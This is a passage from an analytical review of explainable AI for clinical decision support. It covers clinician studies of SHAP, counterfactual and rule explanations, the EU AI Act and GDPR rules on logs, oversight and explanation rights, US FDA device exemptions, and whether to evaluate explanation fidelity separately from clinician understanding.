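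Ten participants wanted explanations to show information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs, instead of routine facts like length of stay. A developer could easily satisfy them by leaving length of stay out of the explanation. But if the model relied heavily on length of stay, clinicians would like the explanation more even though it described the model less faithfully.

Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less once clinicians know from experience that it works. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, because the study did not follow anyone over time. Eleven participants had used decision support that did not involve AI, and the other three had used no computer-based support.

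### SHAP, counterfactuals and rules in cardiology

For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Everyone saw the same patient, for whom a model had used seven laboratory values to predict the risk that heart failure would suddenly worsen. The interviewers introduced three explanations of the prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals, and a rule from a method called Anchors, which looks for conditions that are enough to produce the prediction.

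| | SHAP | Counterfactuals | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who ranked it first | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean rank | 1.26 | 2.20 | 2.53 |
| Participants who said it helped them understand the prediction | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Participants who were unclear about its meaning | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Main attraction | Quick overview | "What if" reasoning | Very fast to read |
| Main complaint | No normal ranges or trends | Slow to read, with some unrealistic changes | Only two laboratory values |

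Six participants initially read the three counterfactuals as successive measurements of the same patient. A doctor who made this mistake in practice might think a patient was improving when nothing had changed. Twelve of the 15 participants said the counterfactuals helped them understand the prediction, so at least three of the six who had misread the table must have said so. The counterfactuals may have helped them once the interviewer had corrected them, but in a hospital there might be nobody to correct the mistake.

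Participants also worried that readers might understand the table but apply it wrongly. One counterfactual gave a lower risk for a higher haemoglobin level, and a cardiologist feared that someone might order a blood transfusion because of it. The counterfactual could have perfect fidelity, because the model's output would fall if the haemoglobin value were higher, but it describes only the model and doesn't imply that a transfusion would help the patient.

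The request for trends raises a similar problem. A cardiologist explained that a steep rise in a laboratory value can matter more than the value itself. Software could easily add a graph of earlier results, which would help the doctor assess the patient. But this model had learned from single measurements, so the graph would not explain its prediction of 83%. A screen that shows both the graph and an explanation of the prediction should label them separately.

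Eight participants wanted more than one kind of explanation, typically the SHAP chart first, with counterfactuals available for difficult cases. This layered design seems sensible, but participants saw only still pictures of the explanations for one patient. Two senior cardiologists had checked beforehand that the explanations were clinically plausible, and the chart's top factor was one cardiologists would expect, NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. The participants' approval is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to a faithful chart with a strange factor at the top.

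*Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) found a similar preference among 11 Dutch clinicians from several specialties, who compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and rules in a simple invented example. The clinicians liked being able to take in attributions at a glance, but the simplicity made some of them suspicious, and one asked, "is it really then that simple?" The doubt is justified because a single number for lactate can hide its interaction with blood pressure. Five participants also asked, unprompted, for background on the model, such as its training and test data.

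### High ratings and agreement with wrong predictions

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked 10 doctors in Pavia, Italy, to rate explanations for predictions that were often wrong. Half the doctors were specialists in emergency medicine and half in infectious diseases, and they reviewed COVID-19 patients from their own hospital. For each patient, they saw a prediction of whether the patient needed admission and three explanations. Two were post-hoc: a SHAP chart and a small decision tree from a method called AraucanaXAI. The third was a Bayesian network, an inherently interpretable model that shows the probabilistic links between inputs in a diagram.

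Of the three formats (SHAP charts, networks and trees), the doctors rated SHAP charts the easiest to understand and the most helpful for making decisions. Two doctors who thought aloud as they worked spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart, 20 to 30 seconds on each network and more than 30 seconds on each tree. But two doctors independently rated each patient's explanations, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on any format.

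Each doctor saw five correct predictions followed by five wrong ones, and knew that some would be wrong. On average, the doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions. Even if they agreed with every correct prediction, they must have agreed with at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones shown in total (72%).

Some of this agreement may have been reasonable. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the hospital's actual decision during the pandemic, and a different decision could sometimes have been justified. The study shows that doctors can rate an explanation highly and still accept most of a model's apparent errors, but it had no group without explanations, so it can't establish that the explanations caused the agreement.

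Bergomi and colleagues reported fidelity scores of 100% for SHAP and 96% for the trees. They calculated fidelity as the share of patients for whom the explanation gave the same prediction as the model. SHAP's contributions add up to the model's output by design, so SHAP could hardly have failed this test. The two contrasting sepsis models, each with 27.5 points for lactate, would also have scored 100%.

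### What ratings can and can't measure

Interviews and ratings are good for finding practical problems. The German cardiologists pointed out that normal ranges were missing, and one said they didn't know what a SHAP value was. The Australian clinicians wanted to know how certain each prediction was and wanted the patient's history taken into account. Developers can easily fix many of these problems before they run an experiment. The misread counterfactuals are particularly valuable because they are observed mistakes, which are direct evidence about interpretability.

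As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people's ratings of explanations measure plausibility, not fidelity. In the German study, 10 of the 15 participants said the SHAP chart matched their own clinical reasoning. They would probably have said the same of a chart with NT-proBNP at the top even if the model had relied mostly on other features.

Clinicians can also believe an explanation contains information that it doesn't. Nine of the German participants felt they could learn something from the SHAP chart about how reliable the prediction was, but an inaccurate model could produce an equally convincing chart.

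Ratings do not measure usefulness. In Kayser's X-ray experiment, people preferred text explanations but did worse with text alone when the AI was wrong. Bergomi and colleagues found that doctors who considered an explanation easy to understand also tended to say it helped them decide. Some may have been rating how easy the decision felt.

### How often studies measure each quality

Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 62 studies and counted 16 that measured fidelity, 10 that measured whether explanations stayed stable when the input changed slightly, and 9 in which clinicians rated their trust in the explanations or agreement with them. They also counted 18 with some clinical validation, but this includes physicians' feedback, usability tests and pilot use, so probably fewer measured clinicians' decisions.

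These proportions may be too high for the field as a whole, because Abbas and colleagues excluded studies that scored below 5 on a 10-point quality checklist that awarded points for evaluating fidelity and involving clinicians. Their figures are also not entirely consistent, since elsewhere they report formal trust scores in 22.5% of studies, which would be 14 studies.

In one reported comparison, clinicians' trust scores were 12 to 18 percentage points higher in studies with accurate models and high-fidelity explanations than in studies that had not measured the quality of their explanations. This might suggest that ratings rise with fidelity, but the studies tested different models, and clinicians may have trusted the more accurate ones because of their accuracy.

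Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations:

| What the study measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 |
| Trust | About 30 |
| Performance on the task | 23 |
| Satisfaction | 11 |
| Whether the explanation was correct about the model's reasoning | 1 |

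The review left out tests that didn't involve people, so the last row greatly understates how often researchers test fidelity. It does show that they rarely test fidelity and people's reactions in the same study. The most common way to measure understanding was to ask participants whether they understood, so that figure is also less impressive than it looks. Many of the studies were small. Of the 41 purely quantitative ones, 21 had 16 participants or fewer.

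Many papers do not evaluate their explanations. Röber and colleagues cite a review of 512 articles on explainable AI in which almost 60% had no evaluation, and Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 heart studies in which almost half had none. Some fields have few explanations to evaluate. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, found that only 16 of 169 studies of kidney disease models reported using an explanation method.

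### How the balance changes between settings

None of these studies directly compared how clinicians use explanations in different settings. The table below is therefore an inference from the nature of the work, and the times are rough estimates:

| Setting | Time for the explanation | Reader | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alert | Seconds | Nurse or doctor, sometimes junior | Examine the patient |
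| Image read | Seconds to a few minutes | Usually a specialist | Look at the image again |
| Outpatient risk discussion | A few minutes | Doctor and patient | Repeat a test, but the outcome lies in the future |
| Case conference | Several minutes or more | Several specialists | Review the whole record together |

The evidence supports brief explanations for intensive-care alerts. Seven of the 14 Australian participants asked for simple, optional explanations, and five wanted graphics they could read at a glance. These preferences suggest that a list of two or three factors is enough, provided the first is faithful, because it may determine what staff check first. If that factor is wrong, a bedside examination can often limit the harm. The full explanation can come later, especially when the alert comes hours before the expected deterioration.

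However, doctors under time pressure do not always prefer the format that is quickest to read. In Pavia, the emergency doctors chose the decision tree as the most suitable explanation in 36% of cases, although the two doctors who thought aloud took longest over it. The infectious disease specialists chose SHAP in 72% of cases, which leaves at most 28% for the tree. One emergency doctor said that the trees resembled the flowcharts they follow in their heads. Doctors may therefore accept a few extra seconds of reading for a familiar format, though this evidence comes from only five doctors in each specialty.

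The closest evidence on reading images comes from the cerebral palsy clinic, although its clinicians watched videos and had time to replay them. It suggests that an expert may only need to know where to look. If so, fidelity about the location would matter more than a detailed account of the model's reasoning. A map that highlighted the wrong part of the lung could lead a radiologist to find nothing there and reject a correct diagnosis. Readers who are able to check a map may still not do it well, since the biased model in Jabbour's experiment misled clinicians even when heat maps highlighted bone.

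In an outpatient discussion, the doctor may have to pass the explanation on to someone with no medical training. Four of the German participants thought the SHAP chart could help them talk to patients, while two had doubts. One cardiologist said patients don't need the numbers and want to know whether things will get better, get worse or stay the same. These are clinicians' opinions of what patients want. Only three of the 82 user studies in the 2025 review evaluated how people with a particular condition interacted with explanations.

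Neither the doctor nor the patient can immediately check a forecast about the coming months, so fidelity matters more here than for an alert. The explanation also has to be short, so it has little room for qualifications. The safest choice is probably to give one or two statements that are true on their own and warn clearly that changing a laboratory value may not change the patient's outcome. Without that warning, a counterfactual could easily sound like medical advice.

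Explanations can be most detailed in a case conference. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues quote a study in which the full explanation was considered more suitable for reviewing a decision later, including in clinical meetings. Röber and colleagues suggest rules or counterfactuals for detailed analysis. With time to prepare, someone could also run ablation tests on the patient's record and bring the results to the meeting.

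A group of specialists can challenge a weak explanation, but they can also use it to win an argument. One junior doctor in the Australian study expected AI tools to become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people would always trust data in black and white more than a colleague's intuition. If the doctor is right, an attractive but unfaithful chart could do more harm in a conference than in an alert read in a hurry, because it could persuade the people who would otherwise have caught the mistake.

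## What the law requires for auditors, clinicians and patients

A hospital that keeps poor records of its sepsis model, or shows its doctors untested explanations, isn't necessarily breaking a law about AI. The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties, but the ones most relevant here don't apply yet. In the United States, the most important rule about explanations helps determine whether software counts as a medical device.

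### The AI Act's new dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, and a clinical model can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is through a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as ranking emergency patients. The second is through the product safety laws listed in Annex I, which include the EU's medical device rules. A medical device that contains AI is generally high-risk if an independent assessor, called a notified body, has to approve it.

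The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed the duties for both routes, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Omnibus was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, so the new dates are law.

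Most diagnostic models qualify as high-risk through the device route. MDCG (2025), a group of member-state experts that advises on device law, lists Class IIa, IIb and III devices as meeting the conditions for high-risk status, along with most laboratory tests. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally falls into one of those classes. The list excludes devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the in-house exemption, so a sepsis model built by a hospital's data team could avoid duties that would apply to a commercial competitor. The lowest-risk devices also fall outside the conditions for high-risk status, although they carry the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the EU. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) is therefore too broad in claiming that the link between the Act and the CE mark ensures that every medical device follows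 the Act's framework.

The high-risk rules will apply to models already on sale before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union explain that whether a model counts as already on sale depends on when the first unit of its type and model reached the market. A manufacturer that sells its first copy of a sepsis model in July 2028 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without adding the logs the Act requires. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those used by some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

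The European Commission could also narrow these duties before they apply, because the Omnibus lets it limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act mostly doesn't apply directly. It didn't move medical devices, although the Commission had proposed doing so in December 2025 in a separate revision of device law.

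### Logs, instructions and oversight

Three of the postponed duties bear directly on explanations. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, they are *Article 12* on logs, *Article 13* on information for deployers, and *Article 14* on human oversight. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, so the hospital is the deployer of the sepsis model.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must make a system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, and help people spot risks, monitor the product after sale and follow its operation in use. The article specifies minimum contents, such as the input data behind a match, only for remote biometric identification, and not for clinical models. A manufacturer could therefore argue that its log complies even if it omits the preprocessing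 or software version an auditor needs to reproduce the woman's 60%.

The Act's minimum period for keeping logs is also short. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different rule. The auditor in the sepsis example arrives after eight months. A hospital that had deleted the log by then would have to argue that six months was appropriate for a model that influences the treatment of a life-threatening illness, which would be difficult. Keeping the log for as long as the medical record would be safer.

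Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that state its accuracy and limitations. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable". The article therefore does not require a table of contributions, or any other explanation, for each patient.

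Article 14 is the most directly relevant to doctors treating patients. The people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness is a weak safeguard. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were free to reject the biased model's predictions, yet their accuracy still fell. A manufacturer could probably meet the wording of Article 14 with training and a warning, without testing whether doctors reject bad advice.

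None of the three articles mentions fidelity, but there is a reasonable case that Articles 13 and 14 depend on it. A doctor can't correctly interpret the 60% using a table that attributes it to lactate when the model relied on the hour of the blood test. The instructions would also be incorrect if they presented that table as the model's reasons. However, the Act sets no test or threshold for fidelity. Article 13 requires the manufacturer to state how accurate the model's outputs are, but not its explanations.

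Barbosa and colleagues describe the Act as technology-neutral because it doesn't prescribe SHAP, heat maps or any other method. This is sensible for a law that has to outlast current software, and technical standards could supply the details. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission must now ask standards bodies for standards that cover the AI Act and existing product law together. Such a standard could require manufacturers who supply explanations to report the results of ablation tests. Without one, each manufacturer and notified body will have to decide what counts as enough evidence.

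### Which patients have a right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out the Act's only right to an explanation for people affected by a decision. The right applies when the decision is based on a high-risk system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and affects their health, safety or fundamental rights in a way they consider adverse. The deployer must then give them a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

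The right is limited to systems listed in Annex III, and being a high-risk medical device isn't enough. Annex III has few medical entries. They include deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, pricing health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of where it draws the line:

| What the system does | Covered by the listed uses? |
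|---|---|
| Ranks patients in an emergency department without clinical assessment or diagnosis | Yes |
| Invites people to mammograms for a public authority and evaluates their eligibility | Yes |
| Identifies people who need preventive care without affecting their access to it | No |
| Estimates healing time to plan the use of beds | No |
| Schedules medical appointments | No |

On this reading, the woman with suspected sepsis probably has no right to an explanation under Article 86, because a probability of sepsis is a diagnostic output. The same goes for a patient whose X-ray a network has misread. Article 86 also would not cover the discharge model that repeated surgeons' notes if a hospital used it only to plan beds.

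The exclusion of diagnostic tools is open to challenge. Annex III refers to emergency patient triage systems without excluding those that make a clinical assessment, and the Omnibus provides for regulated products that also have a use listed in Annex III. If a hospital used the sepsis score to decide which patients a doctor saw first, a patient could argue that it was a triage system as well as a device. The European Commission issued general draft guidance on these questions in May 2026, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), but only the courts can settle what the Act means.

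Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026 because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Every Annex III system now in use reached the market before then, and under the amended transitional rule the Act will apply to such systems only after a significant change in design. Hospitals therefore probably owe few, if any, explanations under Article 86 in December 2026.

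### Why a formula may not be an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, provides a second European right and is fully in force. It lets people subject to certain automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The newer right, in Article 86, applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, takes this to mean that the GDPR comes first.

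The leading ruling on what that information must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), also known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The case concerns credit, not medicine. According to the Court's press release, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because her credit standing was insufficient according to an automated assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, had not properly explained it to her.

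According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the court in Vienna thought the customer should receive extensive information, including the data processed and the mathematical formula behind her score. The Court of Justice instead held that the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation is meant to let her understand the decision and challenge it.

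The word "actually" means that a plausible account of how such scores usually work is not enough. The Court thus asked for fidelity as well as interpretability, although it did not say how to measure either. A printout of every tree in the Sepsis ImmunoScore would therefore fall short because people could not interpret it. A fluent explanation from a language model that had seen only the output would also fall short, since it might not describe how the score was produced.

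The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result. For the sepsis model, that would be a counterfactual, such as the output of 46% had lactate been normal, rather than SHAP's +12. However, changing one value at a time may not be enough. In the model where either sign is enough, a patient with both signs would also need to hear what happens when both values change.

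The Court also held that a company that considers part of the information a trade secret must give that part to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. A judge might therefore examine a formula that would be useless to the customer, while the customer receives a short explanation in plain language.

The ruling's help to patients is limited because it covers only solely automated decisions. A doctor who reads the model's 60% figure, examines the patient and decides on antibiotics has made the decision herself. In another credit case, *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A patient could argue the same about a hospital whose doctors nearly always followed the model, but the argument would be new, and the hospital could reply that its doctors have a professional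 duty to judge each case.

### When US software avoids device regulation

American law approaches explanations from the manufacturer's side. Congress decided in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act, that some software supporting clinical decisions is not a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
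- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on them.

The pneumonia model is a device under the first condition because it analyzes X-rays, however good its heat map is. For software that works from a patient's record, the explanation can determine whether the software is a device.

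In January 2026 the FDA revised its September 2022 guidance. The agency recommends that software meet the last condition by explaining in plain language how it reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on and what its validation found. The professional should also be able to see relevant facts about the individual case, such as missing inputs. The revision is more lenient in one respect, in that the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

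The agency still considers software for time-critical decisions a device, because the clinician has too little time to weigh the recommendation against other information. The 2022 version gave stroke and sepsis alerts as examples. Adding a table of contributions that the doctor has no time to study therefore doesn't exempt a sepsis alarm from regulation.

The condition concerns intended reliance, not measured reliance, but Kayser's participants agreed with the AI more often when it gave them text. A developer could supply a readable explanation, state that doctors should not rely mainly on the software, and still produce a tool that they mainly rely on. "Basis" could also mean either the clinical grounds for a recommendation or the way the model produced it. A doctor may be able to check a recommendation against a guideline and the patient's record without knowing how the model worked. That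 check protects patients from some bad advice, but it would not reveal that the model had used the hour of the blood test.

The exemption also gives developers an incentive to make explanations convincing, because a convincing explanation helps take a product outside device regulation. The FDA doesn't review exempt products before sale, so it may never examine the explanations that helped exempt them.

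### Transparency principles and health-record rules

In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for machine-learning software that is a medical device. The principles recommend telling relevant audiences, including patients and clinicians, about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. They also advise developers to fit the timing and format of the information to each audience. The principles are not binding, and "when available" allows for the possibility that a developer may have no good account of a model's logic to give. The FDA scientists' research framework does include fidelity, but it is not binding either.

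Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required developers of certified electronic health record software to give users access to 31 items of information, called source attributes, about the predictive tools they supply. These include the tool's intended use, its training data and how well it performed in validation. Developers must also analyse risks related to several characteristics of the tool, including intelligibility.

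This is close to the background information that five of the Dutch clinicians asked for, and it would have answered some of the concerns about Epic's opacity. But it describes the model in general and does not explain why a particular patient received a score of 60%. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider deregulation of record software. The proposal needs a final rule to take effect. If the requirements are removed, hospitals that want the information will have to ask for it in their contracts with suppliers.

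### Who must receive what

| Text | Who receives what | Status | Must anyone measure fidelity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers and hospitals: automatic logs of events | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for devices | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Hospitals: instructions and help with interpreting outputs | Postponed to the same dates | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Clinicians overseeing the system: the means to interpret and override it | Postponed to the same dates | No |
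| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by Annex III systems: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies, probably with little effect before December 2027 | No |
| GDPR, as read in the Dun & Bradstreet case | People subject to automated decisions: the procedure and principles actually applied | In force | No, but the account has to be true |
| US exemption for decision support | Clinicians: the basis for each recommendation | In force, as a condition for avoiding device regulation | No |
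| FDA transparency principles | Clinicians, patients and others: use, performance and, when available, logic | Voluntary | No |
| US health-record rule | Users of certified record software: 31 facts about each predictive tool supplied | Began in January 2025; removal proposed in December 2025 | No |

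## Whether audit and clinician understanding need separate evaluations

No law in force requires anyone to measure an explanation's fidelity, so developers and hospitals decide for themselves what to test. One decision is whether a single evaluation can serve both readers of the sepsis model's 60%, the auditor and the doctor. The argument that it can't has four premises:

1. An auditor needs to know whether the explanation correctly reports what the model did.
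2. Clinicians' approval of an explanation, or their success with it, is not evidence of this.
3. A hospital that shows the explanation to doctors needs to know whether they understand it and decide better with it.
4. No score calculated from the model alone can establish this.

A hospital that uses explanations for both audit and clinician understanding therefore needs two evaluations. The claim about approval comes from Jacovi and Goldberg, and the claim about scores comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim. Both claims are largely right, but each needs a qualification.

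### What clinicians' answers can show about the model

Jacovi and Goldberg object to measuring fidelity by people's judgements or by comparison with the correct diagnosis. An explanation has to report the model's reasons even when its prediction is wrong, and comparing explanations with the right answer gives a higher score to those that match what people think the model should do.

Two tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe are an exception. In forward simulation, a person sees the patient's values and the explanation, and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and works out what would have to change to produce a different one. A computer can check either answer by running the model, so nobody's opinion of the explanation affects the score. Jacovi and Goldberg's own survey includes forward simulation among the ways researchers have tried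 to measure fidelity.

Suppose doctors use the table of Shapley values for the first two-input sepsis model to predict what its output would be if lactate were normal. Most would probably answer 32.5% instead of the correct 10%. If nearly all made the same mistake, the table would be the likely cause. If they answered 10% with the table and could only guess without it, that would be good evidence that the table was accurate on this point. Forward simulation is weaker evidence because an explanation can give the answer away. A sentence that calls the risk "high" helps readers predict a high output even if the reasons it gives are false.

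People's performance can therefore be evidence of fidelity if someone compares it with the model's behaviour, but their approval is still not evidence of it. Testing a model with clinicians is also slow, because a shortcut that affects one patient in 200 would rarely appear in the few dozen cases a clinician has time to review.

Auditors do need clinicians for another judgement, which is whether the model's reasons are medically sound, as with asthma in the pneumonia model.

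### What scores can show about clinicians

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider tests without people most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of explanation in question. For example, if trials had established that emergency doctors correct sepsis alerts better when a table has five inputs or fewer, a developer could count the inputs instead of running another trial.

Few such trials exist. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* finds that the usual technical measures, including fidelity, do not correlate directly with clinical utility. Suleiman and colleagues found no kidney disease study that had comprehensively validated its explanations with clinicians. Until more researchers do this kind of validation, nobody can say which score predicts better decisions.

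If an explanation scores poorly on fidelity, testing it with doctors may be pointless. Developers can therefore use fidelity tests to reject an explanation, but not to show that it will help.

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, recommend evaluating the model, interface, users and workflow together. A trial of the whole system is the best evidence of whether patients benefit. But if they don't, the trial alone won't show whether the explanation was false, the doctors misread it or the alert came too late.

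*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) favours evaluations that distinguish plausibility from fidelity, and notes that regulators need evidence of reproducibility and auditability. Rizzo and colleagues go further, treating fidelity as necessary in biomedicine and plausibility as important but not indispensable. This is a reasonable view of plausibility, because a faithful explanation may be surprising. It doesn't extend to interpretability, because a doctor gains nothing from an explanation she can't follow, however faithful it is.

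### Validating the model instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explainability methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation of the model as a more direct way to achieve these goals, and caution against making explainability a requirement.

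This position is strong because validation measures results. If a model has detected sepsis reliably at several hospitals, the doctor has a reason to take its 60% estimate seriously. A table of contributions adds to that reason only if it is faithful for this patient, which she can't check at the bedside. Rajpurkar, a biomedical informatics researcher at Harvard, similarly says in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* that heat maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

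The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes a 2020 talk in which Ghassemi argued that explanations should help people audit and monitor models, while doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because it was trained on a different population. A hospital that followed this advice would test explanations for fidelity but not show them to doctors, so it would not have to evaluate how well doctors understand them.

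Of the 44 publications in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, 27 argue that decision support can be ethically acceptable without explainability, some only in certain contexts, and 17 argue that explainability is required. A major argument against the requirement is that it holds software to a double standard, because other medical decisions can be opaque too. *To explain or not to explain?* reports the related view that health professionals care more about accurate, validated information from a trustworthy source than about how the source produced it.

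Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between validation and explanation a "false dichotomy", since developers can do both. They also argue that the objection to explaining individual predictions applies mainly to images. When a heat map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the network recognised a kidney or something else in the same pixels. Inputs from a health record have clear meanings, so a doctor who learns that BMI and glucose drove a prediction can judge whether that makes sense. This is a good point about interpretability, but it doesn't establish fidelity, because a contribution of 27.5 points for lactate can misrepresent its effect on the prediction even though every doctor knows what lactate is.

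Their stronger point is that explanations can expose a bad model before anyone spends money on a trial. The pneumonia model, for example, would have passed validation on past patients. However, this supports using explanations in audits, which Ghassemi already accepts.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that post-hoc explanations can help doctors even if they only approximate the model's reasoning, just as people rely on human experts whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they had heat maps as well as predictions. Other experiments have found smaller gains or none, so developers cannot assume that explanations will help.

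They also say that explanations can give users a functional understanding of a model, meaning that users can predict how its output would change with its input. This requires a limited form of fidelity, because the explanation must be right about those changes. In one of their own examples, a manager gives lack of money as the reason for rejecting a proposal, but the real reason is fear of what the change would mean for the manager's own role. Lack of money may be a good justification, but finding the money won't change the decision. Similarly, if the sepsis model relied on the hour of the blood test but the display showed lactate as the reason, a normal repeat lactate would leave the predicted risk high, and the doctor wouldn't know why.

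The case for validation limits when hospitals need both evaluations, but it does not refute the argument for keeping them separate. A hospital that shows doctors only the percentage uses explanations only for audit, so it needs to test only their fidelity. If it also shows doctors the explanations, it also needs evidence that doctors understand them and make better decisions as a result.

### One readable model for both readers

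Advocates of inherently interpretable models have a simpler solution. With a short points score, the doctor and the auditor read the same calculation, so there is no separate summary that could be inconsistent with it.

This removes most of the work of testing fidelity. Someone still has to check that the software calculates the score it displays, but that is an ordinary software test. The score also still needs to be tested on people. In the 2020 talk, Ghassemi described a study in which people estimating apartment prices were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its weights than when it was a black box. The result may not carry over to doctors, but it is a good reason not to assume that users will catch a readable model's mistakes.

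The solution also works only if the model is short. If the screen shows only the largest terms of a long additive model, the doctor and the auditor again read different things.

### A short account with the record beneath

A third proposal is to build explanations in layers. The doctor first sees a sentence or two, then can open a table of contributions, and then the full technical record. More detail can slow people down. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 140% longer to answer questions with a detailed diagram of a network's reasoning, while ordinary heat maps did not change their response time.

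*MIND* (2026) applies the idea to a dashboard for mental health clinicians. The top layer shows insights about a patient, and clicking on one opens the charts, survey scores and passages from notes that support it. This lets clinicians check whether an insight is true of the patient. For a risk prediction, they would also need to know whether the model had used that information, because low blood pressure could be visible in the chart and have had no effect on the 60% risk estimate.

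People also may not open the lower layers. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends layers for users who are tired or short of time, but one of its participants reported that people often read only the first sentence. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes systems that hide explanations by default, because users typically want them when they disagree with the AI. This saves time, but a clinician who agrees with a wrong output has little reason to look further.

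*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with kidney and obstetrics clinicians, recommends linking every statement in a summary to the figures it is based on. It also warns that a system that needs constant checking could become a burden. Hospitals therefore can't count on clinicians to catch errors in the summaries.

There is also little evidence that layers work. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (Alamoudi and Solaiman, 2026) draws its guidance on layered explanations partly from a survey of 60 people, 45% of whom preferred text combined with visuals or keywords. But the survey was about a proposed system for summarising patients' reviews of doctors and hospitals, and opinions about a proposal can't establish that people would use the lower layers. A developer should test the first sentence with the other layers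 closed, since many doctors will read it that way.

### When the summary and the record disagree

The most serious objection to separate evaluations is that the auditor's record and the doctor's summary could each pass while contradicting each other. Suppose the record for the woman with suspected sepsis starts from an average output of 35% and lists these contributions:

| Input | Contribution (percentage points) |
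|---|---|
| Hour of the blood test | +18 |
| Lactate | +6 |
| Breathing rate | +4 |
| Platelet count | −3 |
| Output | 60 |

Ablation tests confirm the record, but the doctor's screen reads "High lactate and rapid breathing are the main reasons for this patient's raised risk." In a trial, doctors understand this sentence and make slightly better decisions, because lactate and breathing rate are useful signs of sepsis anyway. The ablation tests and the trial both give good results even though the doctors have a false belief about the model.

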